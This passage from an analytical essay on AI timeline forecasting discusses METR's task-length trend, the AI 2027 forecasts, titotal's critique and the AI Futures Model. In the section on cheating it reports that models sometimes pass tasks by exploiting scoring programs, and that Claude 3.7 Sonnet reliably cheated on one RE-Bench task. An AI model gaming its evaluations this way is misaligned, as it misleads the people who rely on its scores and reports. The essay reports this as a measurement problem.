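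Ordinary benchmarks also gave quick results, but forecasters could not extrapolate them far. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody has yet written tests hard enough for the AI systems of 2035, so there is no score to predict. Task length has no maximum. It also puts very different tasks on one scale, which *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) compares to a common currency.

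METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that AI agents often have the skill for each step of a task but fail to string many steps together. Length was a practical choice of measure because it tracks the ability they lacked.

### Choosing a horizon and extending the line

Forecasters who use task length don't have to guess about the brain, but they still have to decide how long a task AI must complete to reach the milestone. Kwa and colleagues chose one working month, or 167 hours, partly because new employees begin to be useful after about that long. Extending the seven-month trend gave a central date of mid-2029 for software tasks of that length. The faster pace of 2024 and 2025 pointed to 2027, or even late 2026.

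The table starts from a 40-hour horizon in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and applies two constant doubling times.

| 50% horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | spring 2027 | late 2027 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | spring 2028 | end of 2029 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 9.0 | spring 2029 | late 2031 |

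Requiring a ten-year task horizon instead of a one-month horizon delays the date by two years at the faster pace and by four at the slower. If the AI must succeed 80% of the time, and its 80% horizon is a fifth as long as its 50% horizon, each date in the faster column is about eight months later still. METR's data cannot show which row is right, because nobody has seen an AI system replace a research team.

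The trend may also speed up or slow down. The trend line relates horizons to calendar time and has no term for compute, so it does not show what happens when developers can no longer multiply their spending. Kwa and colleagues expected slower growth in compute to slow the trend, and training for agents and the automation of AI research to speed it up. *METR time horizons now 10x year* attributes part of the recent pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Developers could increase it rapidly while it used little of their compute. The post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of that compute. The 3.6-month figure suggests that any such slowdown had been modest by late 2026.

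Other forecasters expect task length to grow faster than exponentially, because they think an AI able to notice and repair its own mistakes could keep working on a task of any length. Each doubling would then be easier than the last. METR found that a steady exponential fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than a faster-than-exponential curve, but growth might speed up only at longer task lengths.

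Even where the trend line is straight, equal increases in time horizon may not be equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. They found that 2-minute tasks are about as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models passed through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, which probably inflates the measured growth rate for those years. This does not explain the growth since then, because difficulty rises almost evenly beyond 30 minutes.

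### Long tasks and cheating

METR can estimate a model's time horizon only if its task suite includes tasks the model fails. By early 2026 the suite had too few such tasks, and the confidence intervals widened. The table combines METR's January values with the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 discussed in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
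|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 (April 2025) | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the revised suite as nearly saturated. In May, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The longer tasks in the November release address this, but their lengths are harder to establish. A professional may need a week for one attempt, and many attempts fail. As of January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the lengths of the rest.

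Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the human times come from a small and unrepresentative group. Such an error matters less for the trend than for any single horizon. If METR's professionals take twice as long as typical ones on every task, all the horizons double and the doubling time stays the same. But if the estimates become more inflated as tasks get longer, the trend looks faster than it is, and METR has timed so few long tasks that it can hardly check for this.

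The result also depends on how METR treats cheating. A model sometimes passes by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR searches for such runs with AI tools and keywords, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. Suppose a model passes 60% of its attempts at ten-hour tasks, and a quarter of those passes turn out to be cheating. With the β of 0.86 used earlier, its horizon is 16 hours if the passes stand, 11.5 hours if METR discards the cheating runs, and just under 8 hours if METR counts them as failures. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for someone who needs the work done, but it may understate what the model could do if it attempted the task honestly.

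### Horizons on different kinds of work

An AI's horizon is far longer on tasks where it can easily check its own work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that in March 2026 the 50% horizon on such software tasks, when they needed no new ideas, was between a month and several years. That is about 20 times as long as on METR's suite. The post's author had expected it to be only four times as long, and nearly doubled his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028.

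An AI working on a large program can write a set of tests and keep changing the program until they pass, so a wrong turn wastes time but rarely ruins the project. In the author's trials, AI systems did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on each of two large programs, though the code was poor. On an AI research problem that other people had already optimised, they did between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of work, because they were bad at choosing which ideas to pursue. Most AI research needs either expensive experiments or good judgement. These estimates are one person's rough judgements from their own trials.

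METR's own tests of less tidy work also gave weaker results:

- In the original study, models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with unclear feedback, than on tidy ones of the same length. Their performance improved at a similar rate on both.
- In July 2026, METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already made 33 times faster. The best two gained about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, and METR reckoned that people spend about $2,500 for each 1%.
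- For the November release, METR asked models to design new tests of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, says METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

### Naam's comparison with company data

In November 2026 the writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that time horizons measured on benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do inside the companies that build it. Using data the companies had published, he estimated the 80% horizon on real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure was adjusted upward to account for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates on METR's scale were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. He also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than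 the forecasts implied.

The multiples compare company data with extrapolations. Naam's benchmark figures are task lengths converted from each model's score on Epoch AI's general capability index. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's chart, four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, is 15 times his OpenAI figure.

Much of a gap that size could arise because METR bases task lengths on the times of hired professionals who start each task with no knowledge of the project. When Kwa and colleagues tested real changes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and AI performance matched what the contractors' times predicted. A task that an OpenAI researcher would finish in 16 minutes might therefore take a newcomer between one and five hours. METR had already warned on its results page that an eight-hour horizon does not mean eight hours of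 an experienced employee's work, and Naam acknowledges that METR and the AI Futures Project expected a gap.

His claim about growth is more damaging to forecasts, because a widening gap changes the slope of the trend instead of only delaying the forecast date. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to each month's two success rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The same fit gives an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October.

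So Naam's conclusion holds at 80% success but mostly doesn't at 50%, where the doubling time inside OpenAI was only somewhat longer than METR's 3.6 months. The 80% values are less reliable because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the two groups used here. But they are consistent with the large differences in success between kinds of work, from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models. An AI that fails at some kinds of short tasks will have a low 80% horizon even if it can complete long tasks of other kinds.

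OpenAI cautioned that staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If researchers handed over harder work each month, the agents improved faster than their success rates did. METR's suite avoids this weakness in the company data.

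## The benchmarks-and-gaps model of April 2025

The AI Futures Project used METR's trend in a forecast within weeks of the trend's publication. In its scenario *AI 2027*, a company develops a superhuman coder in March 2027, and a supplement estimates the date by two methods. The simpler method extends METR's trend until it reaches the time horizon a superhuman coder would need. The other, which Eli Lifland trusted more, estimates when AI will do well on a benchmark of AI research tasks, then adds the time needed to progress from there to real engineering at an AI company.

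In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) define a superhuman coder by the number and speed of the AI agents a company could run. With 5% of its compute budget, the company could run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer. The agents must be able to carry out experiments but need not decide which are worth running. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who was at Harvard and a part-time intern at METR, chose their inputs separately. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch supplied a third set of inputs for the second method.

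### Extending the time horizon

The first method starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in METR's tests. Lifland thought AI could take over a company's coding once it reliably completed real tasks that take the best engineers six months. He raised the six months to ten years on METR's scale, because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and the people it timed were less expert and knew less about the project. His 80% range for the required horizon ran from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's median estimate of it was a month and a half. METR's human testers had a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so he thought AI might do much of the coding long before its horizon reached years.

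Lifland and Jurkovic both put the doubling time at about 4.5 months, between the 7 months METR had measured since 2019 and the 3.5 months since 2024. Leaving aside any help AI gave to research, Lifland gave a 45% chance that this pace would stay constant, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before (a superexponential curve), and a 10% chance that doublings would take steadily longer. Jurkovic gave the same three outcomes 50%, 40% and 10%.

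The table works out the wait from median inputs, before any speed-up of research.

| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months (Jurkovic) | 9.9 | 45 months | 29 months |
| Ten working years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

The stricter horizon adds more than two years if the doubling time is constant, but only eight months on the superexponential curve. Both forecasters then added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough. They subtracted about one month because companies may have better models in-house than the public ones METR tested.

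### From RE-Bench to real engineering

RE-Bench is METR's set of seven research engineering problems, such as making low-level code run faster or fine-tuning a small language model. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and a score of 1 means matching a strong reference solution. People typically scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. By April 2025 the best AI result was about 0.6, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it could make many attempts and keep the best one. Lifland and Jurkovic used only five of the tasks. They dropped one because a model could pass it by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it.

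The forecasters counted the benchmark as saturated at a score of 1.5, which beats about 95% of human attempts and is roughly what the best person would average. An S-shaped curve fitted to past scores, with an assumed ceiling of about 2, reached 1.5 in 2026. For the simulation, the forecasters set their own ranges for the saturation date. Jurkovic's 80% range ran from August 2025 to November 2026, while Lifland and FutureSearch used September 2025 to January 2031.

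An AI that scored 1.5 would still have worked only on small programs with a clear score. The forecasters listed what else it would need and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress.

| Gap | What the AI must also be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long projects at 80% reliability, with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
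| Engineering complexity | Large changes in codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, with no tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | Work on the actual projects of AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many agents, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
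| Other | Whatever the list leaves out | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Each milestone includes all the earlier ones, so the AI crosses the gaps in order and the simulation adds up the times. The ranges for these times are very wide, with Lifland's 80% range for the feedback gap running from 0.8 to 45 months. The simulation also correlates the gaps, so when one is hard to cross in a run, others tend to be hard too.

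Only the estimates for the time-horizon and cost gaps are based on much data. Lifland estimated the feedback gap by multiplying three guesses: how much harder RE-Bench would be without repeated scored attempts, how far that was from truly vague work, and how much of the difficulty an AI would already have overcome by learning to manage long projects. He admitted that progress on tidy, easily checked tasks had kept surprising him, while its practical effect had been smaller than he expected. That is a reason to distrust a short estimate for this gap in particular.

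### Research speed-up and the resulting dates

In the model, a month of progress at the 2024 pace takes less than a calendar month once AI helps with research. Lifland and Jurkovic attributed half of AI progress in 2024 to better algorithms and half to more compute, and applied the speed-up only to the algorithmic half. By the time a superhuman coder arrives, Lifland expected algorithms to improve 8.5 times as fast as they would without AI's help, so overall progress would be about 4.75 times as fast. Jurkovic's multiplier was 5.5. The pace rises exponentially as the AI crosses the gaps. With Lifland's medians and the formula in the published code, gaps that would take 42.5 months to cross at the 2024 pace take 21 to 22 calendar months.

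The program repeats this many times, drawing new values for the uncertain inputs in each run. These are the median dates for the superhuman coder:

| Forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 | 2027 | none |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| All things considered | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

Lifland's own median was two years later than his preferred model's, mostly because he expected the factors the model omitted to slow progress more than they sped it up. With his inputs, the model's most likely year was 2027, as in the scenario, but its 80% range ran from 2025 to beyond 2050.

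### Where compute enters

Both methods measure the distance to the superhuman coder in months, so neither has a compute requirement that someone could lower, as Crox did in Davidson's model. The 5% in the definition limits what the company may spend on running the agents, not on training them.

Compute appears instead as part of the rate of progress. It accounts for half of the 2024 pace. Lifland and Jurkovic halved compute growth from 2029 because they expected developers to struggle to keep raising their spending. They also slowed the human contribution to research from about 2028, when they expected the number of researchers to grow more slowly. A forecaster who expected a chip shortage could therefore lower compute growth, but could not say how many FLOP the shortage would make unattainable.

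The median wait in Lifland's time-horizon model was about 60 months at the 2024 pace. If effective compute was growing 12x a year, as Crox estimated, that wait implies growth of roughly 5.4 orders of magnitude. Crox had allowed 5.3 for the full automation of AI research, a harder milestone, so the two forecasts were closer than their methods suggest. The AI Futures Project did not state the conversion explicitly until its replacement model of December 2025.

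### The May 2025 revision

A month after publication, Lifland revised both models in response to suggestions from a reader, Peter Johnson. His median moved from December 2028 to March 2030 in the benchmarks-and-gaps model, and from August 2027 to February 2029 in the time-horizon model. He estimated the effect of each change separately, in months added to the median:

| Change | Time-horizon extension | Benchmarks and gaps |
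|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to software research | +13 | +8 |
| Superexponential growth more likely at longer horizons | +5 | −1 |
| Uncertainty about the share of progress due to software | +3 | +2 |
| That share raised from 50% to 55% | −1 | −3 |
| New schedule for growth in research staff | 0 | +4 |
| New schedule for growth in compute | 0 | +2 |
| Uncertainty about how fast doublings shorten | +1 | +1 |

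(The effects overlap and vary slightly between simulations, so they do not add up exactly to the changes of 18 and 15 months.)

The largest change came from Davidson's framework. In the first version, research that went four times as fast produced four times as much algorithmic progress. In the revised version, each further gain of a given size requires developers to double their cumulative research effort. AI assistance therefore adds less progress, because part of the extra work only offsets the growing difficulty. No new test of AI systems prompted any of the seven changes. Compute also changed, but this accounted for only two months of the revision in one model and none of it in the other.

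### titotal's critique

In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique of the forecast, aimed mainly at the time-horizon method. Johnson's changes had already dealt with part of the critique. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025) replied in detail that December in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, conceding several errors but defending the approach.

titotal's main target was the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes t months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, an infinite number of doublings takes

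> t + td + td² + … = t ÷ (1 − d)

With t at 4.5 months and d at 0.9, the formula gives 45 months. The horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028, not counting any help from AI research. The starting horizon does not appear in the formula, so an AI limited to 15-nanosecond tasks in 2025 would reach an infinite horizon on the same date as one limited to 15-minute tasks.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change the doubling time. They assume that doublings get easier as the AI becomes more capable, so an AI with a much shorter horizon would take much longer to double it. Getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings. Extending the curve back through those doublings makes the first one last about 16 years and delays the infinite horizon by about 160 years. This answers the objection logically, but the forecast still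 depends heavily on two numbers that the data barely constrain. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last instead of 10%, the time to an infinite horizon would rise from 45 months to 90.

They offered two arguments for expecting a curve of this general kind:

- Because METR measures a task's length in human time, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have no longest task, and its horizon would be infinite. An exponential curve never gets there, so if such an AI is possible with a finite amount of effective compute, growth must at some point become faster than exponential.
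- Long tasks depend on planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes, and people use these skills over and over within one project. Learning them helps with all long tasks at once, whereas short tasks depend more on separate pieces of knowledge. Going from 1,000 years to 2,000 should therefore be easier than going from one minute to two.

To test the first argument, they imagined human coders working 100 times as fast. Even if one attempt at a task had only a 2% chance of success, at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed about 87% of the time. If the coders could recognise a success, they would therefore clear the 80% threshold at any task length where a single attempt had a 2% chance.

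Both arguments are more convincing about very long horizons than about the next few years. Lifland's intuition was that doublings would become noticeably easier at horizons somewhere between weeks and months, so he thought the model's curve rose too quickly at short horizons. Even so, he and Kokotajlo thought in December that they should have given such growth a probability above 45%, though they conceded that METR's recent data were weak evidence for it. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 26 minutes implied a doubling time of about seven months measured from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or about four months measured from the publication of their forecast.

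### Past data and the errors in the code

titotal also ran the model backwards from 2025 and found that it fitted the past badly. In the years before 2025 it gave research multipliers below 1, as if AI assistance had slowed researchers down. The cause turned out to be a programming error. Lifland had meant the speed-up to start from the small amount AI already added, about 0.1, and grow exponentially to 7.5. The code applied the growth to the whole multiplier, from 1.1 to 8.5. Halfway to the superhuman coder, research was supposed to go 1.87 times as fast, but in the code it went 3.06 times as fast.

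If the remaining progress would take 60 months at the 2024 pace, the faulty formula gives a wait of about 31 calendar months and the intended formula gives about 39. In the full simulation, fixing the error delayed the time-horizon median by nine months.

With the error fixed, the superexponential curve matched past horizons much better, though the constant-doubling curve matched the earliest ones worse. Lifland and Kokotajlo admitted that the good fit was largely luck, since they had not checked it before publication. The fit is also weak support for the superexponential curve because, as they agreed with titotal, many different curves fit the few horizons METR had measured, and those curves give very different dates.

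The *AI 2027* website also had an error in a widely seen graph, which plotted METR's data beside a curve that neither method had produced. Lifland had drawn the curve to illustrate each doubling of the horizon getting 15% easier, but a coding mistake applied the 15% to doublings of the horizon's logarithm. In April 2025, OpenAI's new models had seemed to confirm this faster curve. Lifland and Kokotajlo apologised and pointed out that a typical run of the real model would have shown shorter horizons for 2025, so the same results would have looked even more favourable to early dates. That is true for the speed of progress, but they accepted that the results were little help in judging whether growth was superexponential.

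titotal objected to the RE-Bench step as well. The fitted curve never entered the simulation, which used each forecaster's own range of dates, and titotal could see no purpose in forecasting the benchmark at all. Lifland and Kokotajlo "basically" agreed. They blamed a lack of time and left RE-Bench out of the next model. They also withdrew an argument for superexponential growth based on the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it.

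The forecasters paid titotal $500 for the corrections. The May revision and the fix to the speed-up error together moved Lifland's time-horizon median from August 2027 to November 2029, and his probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The scenario was still possible under the revised forecast, but a forecast that moves by more than two years when it is corrected gives little support to any particular year.

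titotal's broader complaint was that nobody should base life decisions on a model without strong theory or tests behind it. Lifland answered with the choice of whether to go to law school, which takes years to pay off. A person who ignores AI forecasts when deciding is in effect assuming that AGI is far away. He thought an imperfect model combined with judgement was better than judgement alone. That is a fair defence of making estimates, though it also applies to much simpler models. With Lifland's ten-year horizon and METR's original seven-month doubling time, a plain extrapolation arrives in late 2034.

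### FutureSearch's later dates

Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch explained his team's dissent in *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast*. FutureSearch accepted the method, roughly agreed about when AI would saturate RE-Bench, and estimated an even shorter time-horizon gap than Lifland did. The disagreement was about what METR's trend leaves out, and four gaps account for most of it.

Feedback was the biggest gap. Developers train AI on work that people or automatic tests can score. Schwarz found it hard to see how, for a project that takes a person six months, researchers could produce training examples or check the AI's work in much less time. Lifland expected skill at long tasks to solve most of this problem, but Schwarz doubted it would.

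On engineering complexity, Lifland had treated larger codebases as a continuation of the trend, counting a fourfold increase in code as two doublings. FutureSearch thought that changing 20,000 lines in a 500,000-line program was a different kind of work, and that developers might have to create artificial training data for it, which could take a long time to get right.

Schwarz's team also expected the cost of running AI to fall by about 10x a year, whereas Lifland had relied on an Epoch AI estimate of 50x and a much steeper fall on RE-Bench. Lifland later found a mistake in how he had estimated this gap. He had treated cost and speed as one improvement, but the superhuman coder needs 30 times as many agents, each 30 times as fast. He counted a tenfold increase in speed as equivalent to a hundredfold increase in the number of workers, so the coder needs the equivalent of 30 × 30², or 27,000,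 times as much labour. His corrected estimates were nine months from the RE-Bench data and 22 months from Epoch AI's. FutureSearch's estimate of 13.5 months is between the two, and his original estimate of 6.9 months is below both.

Schwarz thought the most likely unforeseen difficulty was communication between agents. Even when people choose the project, a team of agents has to decide which approach to try first, divide up the work and combine the results. FutureSearch's model gave a median of January 2032. The team moved it to November 2033 to allow for government intervention, international crises, trouble at the AI companies and the possibility that those companies would prioritize other work.

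Allowing more time for unknown gaps does not fully answer the objection that new gaps will appear once AI has closed the listed ones. The forecasters wrote the list before any system had reached the first milestone, and it contains only gaps they already knew how to describe. Lifland himself wondered whether he was underestimating work that is hard to describe as tasks. The METR trial of July 2026 suggests that the list omits the difficulty of improving work that capable people have already optimised. AI systems in that trial barely improved on the volunteers' training record, even though the task had a clear score, much like a RE-Bench problem.

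Later evidence favours FutureSearch's estimate of 18 months for the feedback gap over Lifland's six and Jurkovic's three. At doubling times of 3.6 to 4.5 months, Redwood Research's factor of 20 between easily checked software tasks and METR's suite corresponds to 16 to 19 months of progress. The comparison is loose because METR's ordinary tasks also have automatic scoring, but that would tend to make the full gap larger than this calculation suggests.

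### The RE-Bench forecast and later progress

In the ranges for saturation, Jurkovic's median was near the start of 2026 and Lifland's was near the end. Other forecasters soon gave later dates. In August 2025, the median answer to Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve an score of 1.5 or higher* (2025) was 31 March 2027, from only 13 forecasters. By late October, the median was 30 July 2027. The question was still open, so the first months of Jurkovic's range had passed without a recognised result.

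Forecasters had also disagreed widely about how far scores would rise in 2025. In Metaculus' *What will be the best normalized score achieved* (2024), the community estimated that the best score on all seven tasks by the end of 2025 would be 0.933. Two months later, a smaller group answering Metaculus' *What will be the best normalized score achieved* (2025) estimated 1.45, almost the saturation level.

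These are expectations, and METR's time horizons allow only an indirect check on them for 2026. Lifland expected an AI that saturated RE-Bench to have an 80% horizon of about 2.5 hours measured against top experts. He and Kokotajlo put the equivalent on METR's usual scale at perhaps five times that, or about 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was four hours, well short of that level. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon of a working week would imply an 80% horizon of roughly eight hours, if the usual ratio of five between the two horizons held. On this conversion, AI would saturate the benchmark around the end of 2026, close to Lifland's median and just after Jurkovic's range.

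AI may have saturated RE-Bench sooner, because the benchmark gives continual scores and AI does best on work it can check. However, to count as saturation, a high score must also be achieved without unfair advantages and at no more than the cost of a person. Whether or not AI has met those conditions, the later stages of the forecast look more doubtful than this one. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed about two thirds of the company's own four-to-eight-hour research tasks, while the RE-Bench milestone corresponds to about 60% success at eight hours against the best human experts.

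## Task length converted into a compute requirement

The AI Futures Project replaced its benchmarks-and-gaps model in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which brings back a compute requirement. The group sets this requirement by extrapolating the relation between METR's time horizon and effective compute to the horizon an automated coder would need. It considers measured performance better evidence than comparisons with the brain. The rest of the model works much like Davidson's, with AI automating part of the research that raises effective compute.

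In the comments on the LessWrong post *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), one of the developers explained that the model uses the time horizon only to forecast the effective compute an automated coder needs. Biological anchors, such as estimates of the brain's computation, could supply that figure instead. The developer would have liked to use several methods, but the team ran out of time before the launch.

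### Relating horizons to compute

The AI Futures Model replaces the release dates on METR's trend line with effective compute and then works back to a date:

1. It simulates the growth of effective compute with only people doing the research. This gives an effective compute for every release date, and so for every measured horizon.
2. The forecaster sets the present doubling time of the horizon, and how much easier or harder each doubling is than the one before.
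3. The forecaster chooses the 80% horizon that an automated coder needs. The effective compute at which the curve reaches that horizon is the compute requirement. (Users can add a further gap on top.)
4. The model runs forward again, this time with AI helping in the research, until effective compute reaches the requirement.

If effective compute grows tenfold a year and the horizon doubles every six months, each doubling takes half an order of magnitude more effective compute, or about 3.2x. If growth in effective compute later slows to about 3.2x a year, the next doubling will take a full year, whereas extrapolating the trend by date would still give six months.

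The model counts effective compute at the efficiency of present-day training methods, so its base year is 2025. Cotra and Davidson had used 2020.

### The horizon an automated coder needs

Kokotajlo set the required 80% horizon at three years of human work, and Lifland set his at about 125 years. No benchmark contains tasks this long, so the project assumes an extended version of METR's suite that nobody has built. A very long horizon allows for the gap between METR's tidy tasks and real engineering. Lifland had already required ten years in April 2025 because of that gap. One commenter defended such a long horizon as a way to account for what experienced staff know but never write down.

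Thomas Kwa of METR, who led the original time-horizon paper, thought that well before AI reached even a three-year horizon, research would be limited by experiments and the choice of research directions rather than by coding. Kokotajlo agreed that 125 years was too long. Kwa also doubted that a three-year horizon had a clear meaning, since it could describe an AI that replaces a person on a three-year project with the usual guidance from a manager, or one that needs less guidance. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) pointed out that all its tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months involves collaboration. Reasonable people could therefore extend the task suite in different ways and get quite different trends.

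Kokotajlo had his own doubts about relying so heavily on METR's data. The people METR timed on longer tasks seemed to be more skilled than those it timed on short ones. The curve fitting can also give a model a shorter measured horizon when it improves at some group of tasks and gets no worse at the rest. He worried that METR would stop measuring horizons by 2027, since longer tasks cost so much more to build and time. METR did add tasks to its suite a month later, in January 2026.

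### The requirement in orders of magnitude

The project's posts give dates instead of a requirement in FLOP, but the dates can be converted into a rough figure using a growth rate for effective compute. Forethought, a research organisation, estimates recent growth at about 10x a year. In a simpler model that Kwa published in February 2026, METR assumes annual growth of 5x for software and 2.6x for compute, or 13x combined.

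The table uses 13x, a starting 80% horizon of 27 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025), and the 5.5-month doubling time that the forecasters used then. In the last column, each doubling is 10% easier than the one before, an illustrative rate.

| 80% horizon needed | Doublings | Orders of magnitude needed, equal doublings | Orders of magnitude needed, each doubling 10% easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years (Kokotajlo) | 13.7 | 7.0 | 3.9 |
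| 125 years (Lifland) | 19.1 | 9.7 | 4.4 |

The two forecasters' horizons differ by a factor of about 40. If successive doublings get easier, that difference changes the compute requirement by only half an order of magnitude, or less than six months of growth. The shape of the curve has a far larger effect, changing Lifland's requirement by more than five orders of magnitude.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Adding the distances in the table to that figure gives requirements from 4 × 10²⁹ to about 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP at 2025 efficiency. Crox's requirement for fully automating AI research, about 7 × 10³⁰ in the same units, is near the bottom of this range, and GATE's 3 × 10³⁶ is above it.

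Working backwards from the forecast date gives a similar answer. Lifland's run had a median of late 2030 for the automated coder, about five years away. Five years of growth comes to 5.6 orders of magnitude at 13x a year, or 5.0 at Forethought's 10x. A much higher figure of 8.3 is also possible, because Lifland told a commenter that the model counts the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, or about 46x a year. The choice of rate has little effect on the forecast date, because a higher estimate of past growth raises both the compute requirement and the expected future growth.

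### Whether doublings get easier

A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* objected that the project's infinite-horizon argument for easier doublings concerns only how horizons relate to effective compute. If horizons rise sharply at a lower level of effective compute than expected, that does not by itself make AI more useful to researchers at that level. The commenter thought the compute requirement should fall somewhat, but less than the model implies.

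Lifland replied that a very long horizon is direct evidence that an AI can do the work of an automated coder. This assumes that the horizon has a fixed meaning, which METR's note gives good reason to doubt for horizons beyond a few months. Kokotajlo partly conceded the point, saying that anyone who insists on an exponential must interpret a given horizon differently, which would probably change the required horizon too. The two settings that most affect the compute requirement are therefore hard to choose separately.

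He also did not consider the faster trend since 2024 strong evidence that doublings were getting easier. Other benchmarks had sped up at the same time, even though nobody expects their scores to grow faster than exponentially. He thought the speedup more likely came from the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, which would slow once it used most of the training compute.

When he ran the model with equal doublings and left his other settings alone, the model predicted that the automated coder would arrive in 2034, five years later than before. With equal doublings and a doubling time of about four months, it predicted 2030. A forecaster who rejects the theoretical argument can therefore still get an early date from the recent data.

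### Slower growth in compute and staff

The model assumes that developers will find it harder to keep increasing their compute and research staff. Kwa's simpler model uses an approximation of that model's compute forecast. Compute grows 2.6x a year until 2029 and 2x in 2030, after which the annual rate falls gradually to 1.25x by 2058. Physical compute takes 2.4 years to grow tenfold at 2.6x a year, 3.3 years at 2x and about ten years at 1.25x.

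A high requirement therefore adds more years to the forecast than its size suggests. If growth held steady at 13x a year, the 9.7 orders of magnitude in the table would take less than nine years, and the requirement would be met in 2034. A run of the model with equal doublings puts the automated coder in 2049. This is the late date in Kwa's criticism that one parameter could move the forecast by two decades. Slower growth after 2029 probably explains most of the 15-year difference.

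*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also treats the time horizon as a function of compute, but assumes that algorithmic progress is proportional to the growth of compute. Under OpenAI's projection of its compute, the paper forecasts that AI will reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks seven years later than a simple extension of METR's trend implies.

One commenter thought that forecasters should keep extending METR's trend as a straight line until AI is close to automating coding. He argued that someone who had forecast semiconductors in 1990 from investment instead of dates would have done badly, and in his plots, chip progress followed time slightly more closely than it followed cumulative investment. Another commenter cited a 2013 comparison of 62 technologies by Nagy and colleagues, which found that cumulative production predicted costs slightly better than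 time did, although the two were hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially. Similarly, AI compute has grown so steadily since 2019 that forecasters can hardly tell from METR's past data whether horizons follow compute or time.

### Feedback from automated coding

The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Two conditions determine the curve. AI must do all coding tasks at the compute requirement, and its present effect on coders must match the forecaster's estimate. A higher requirement therefore also means that AI helps less before compute reaches it.

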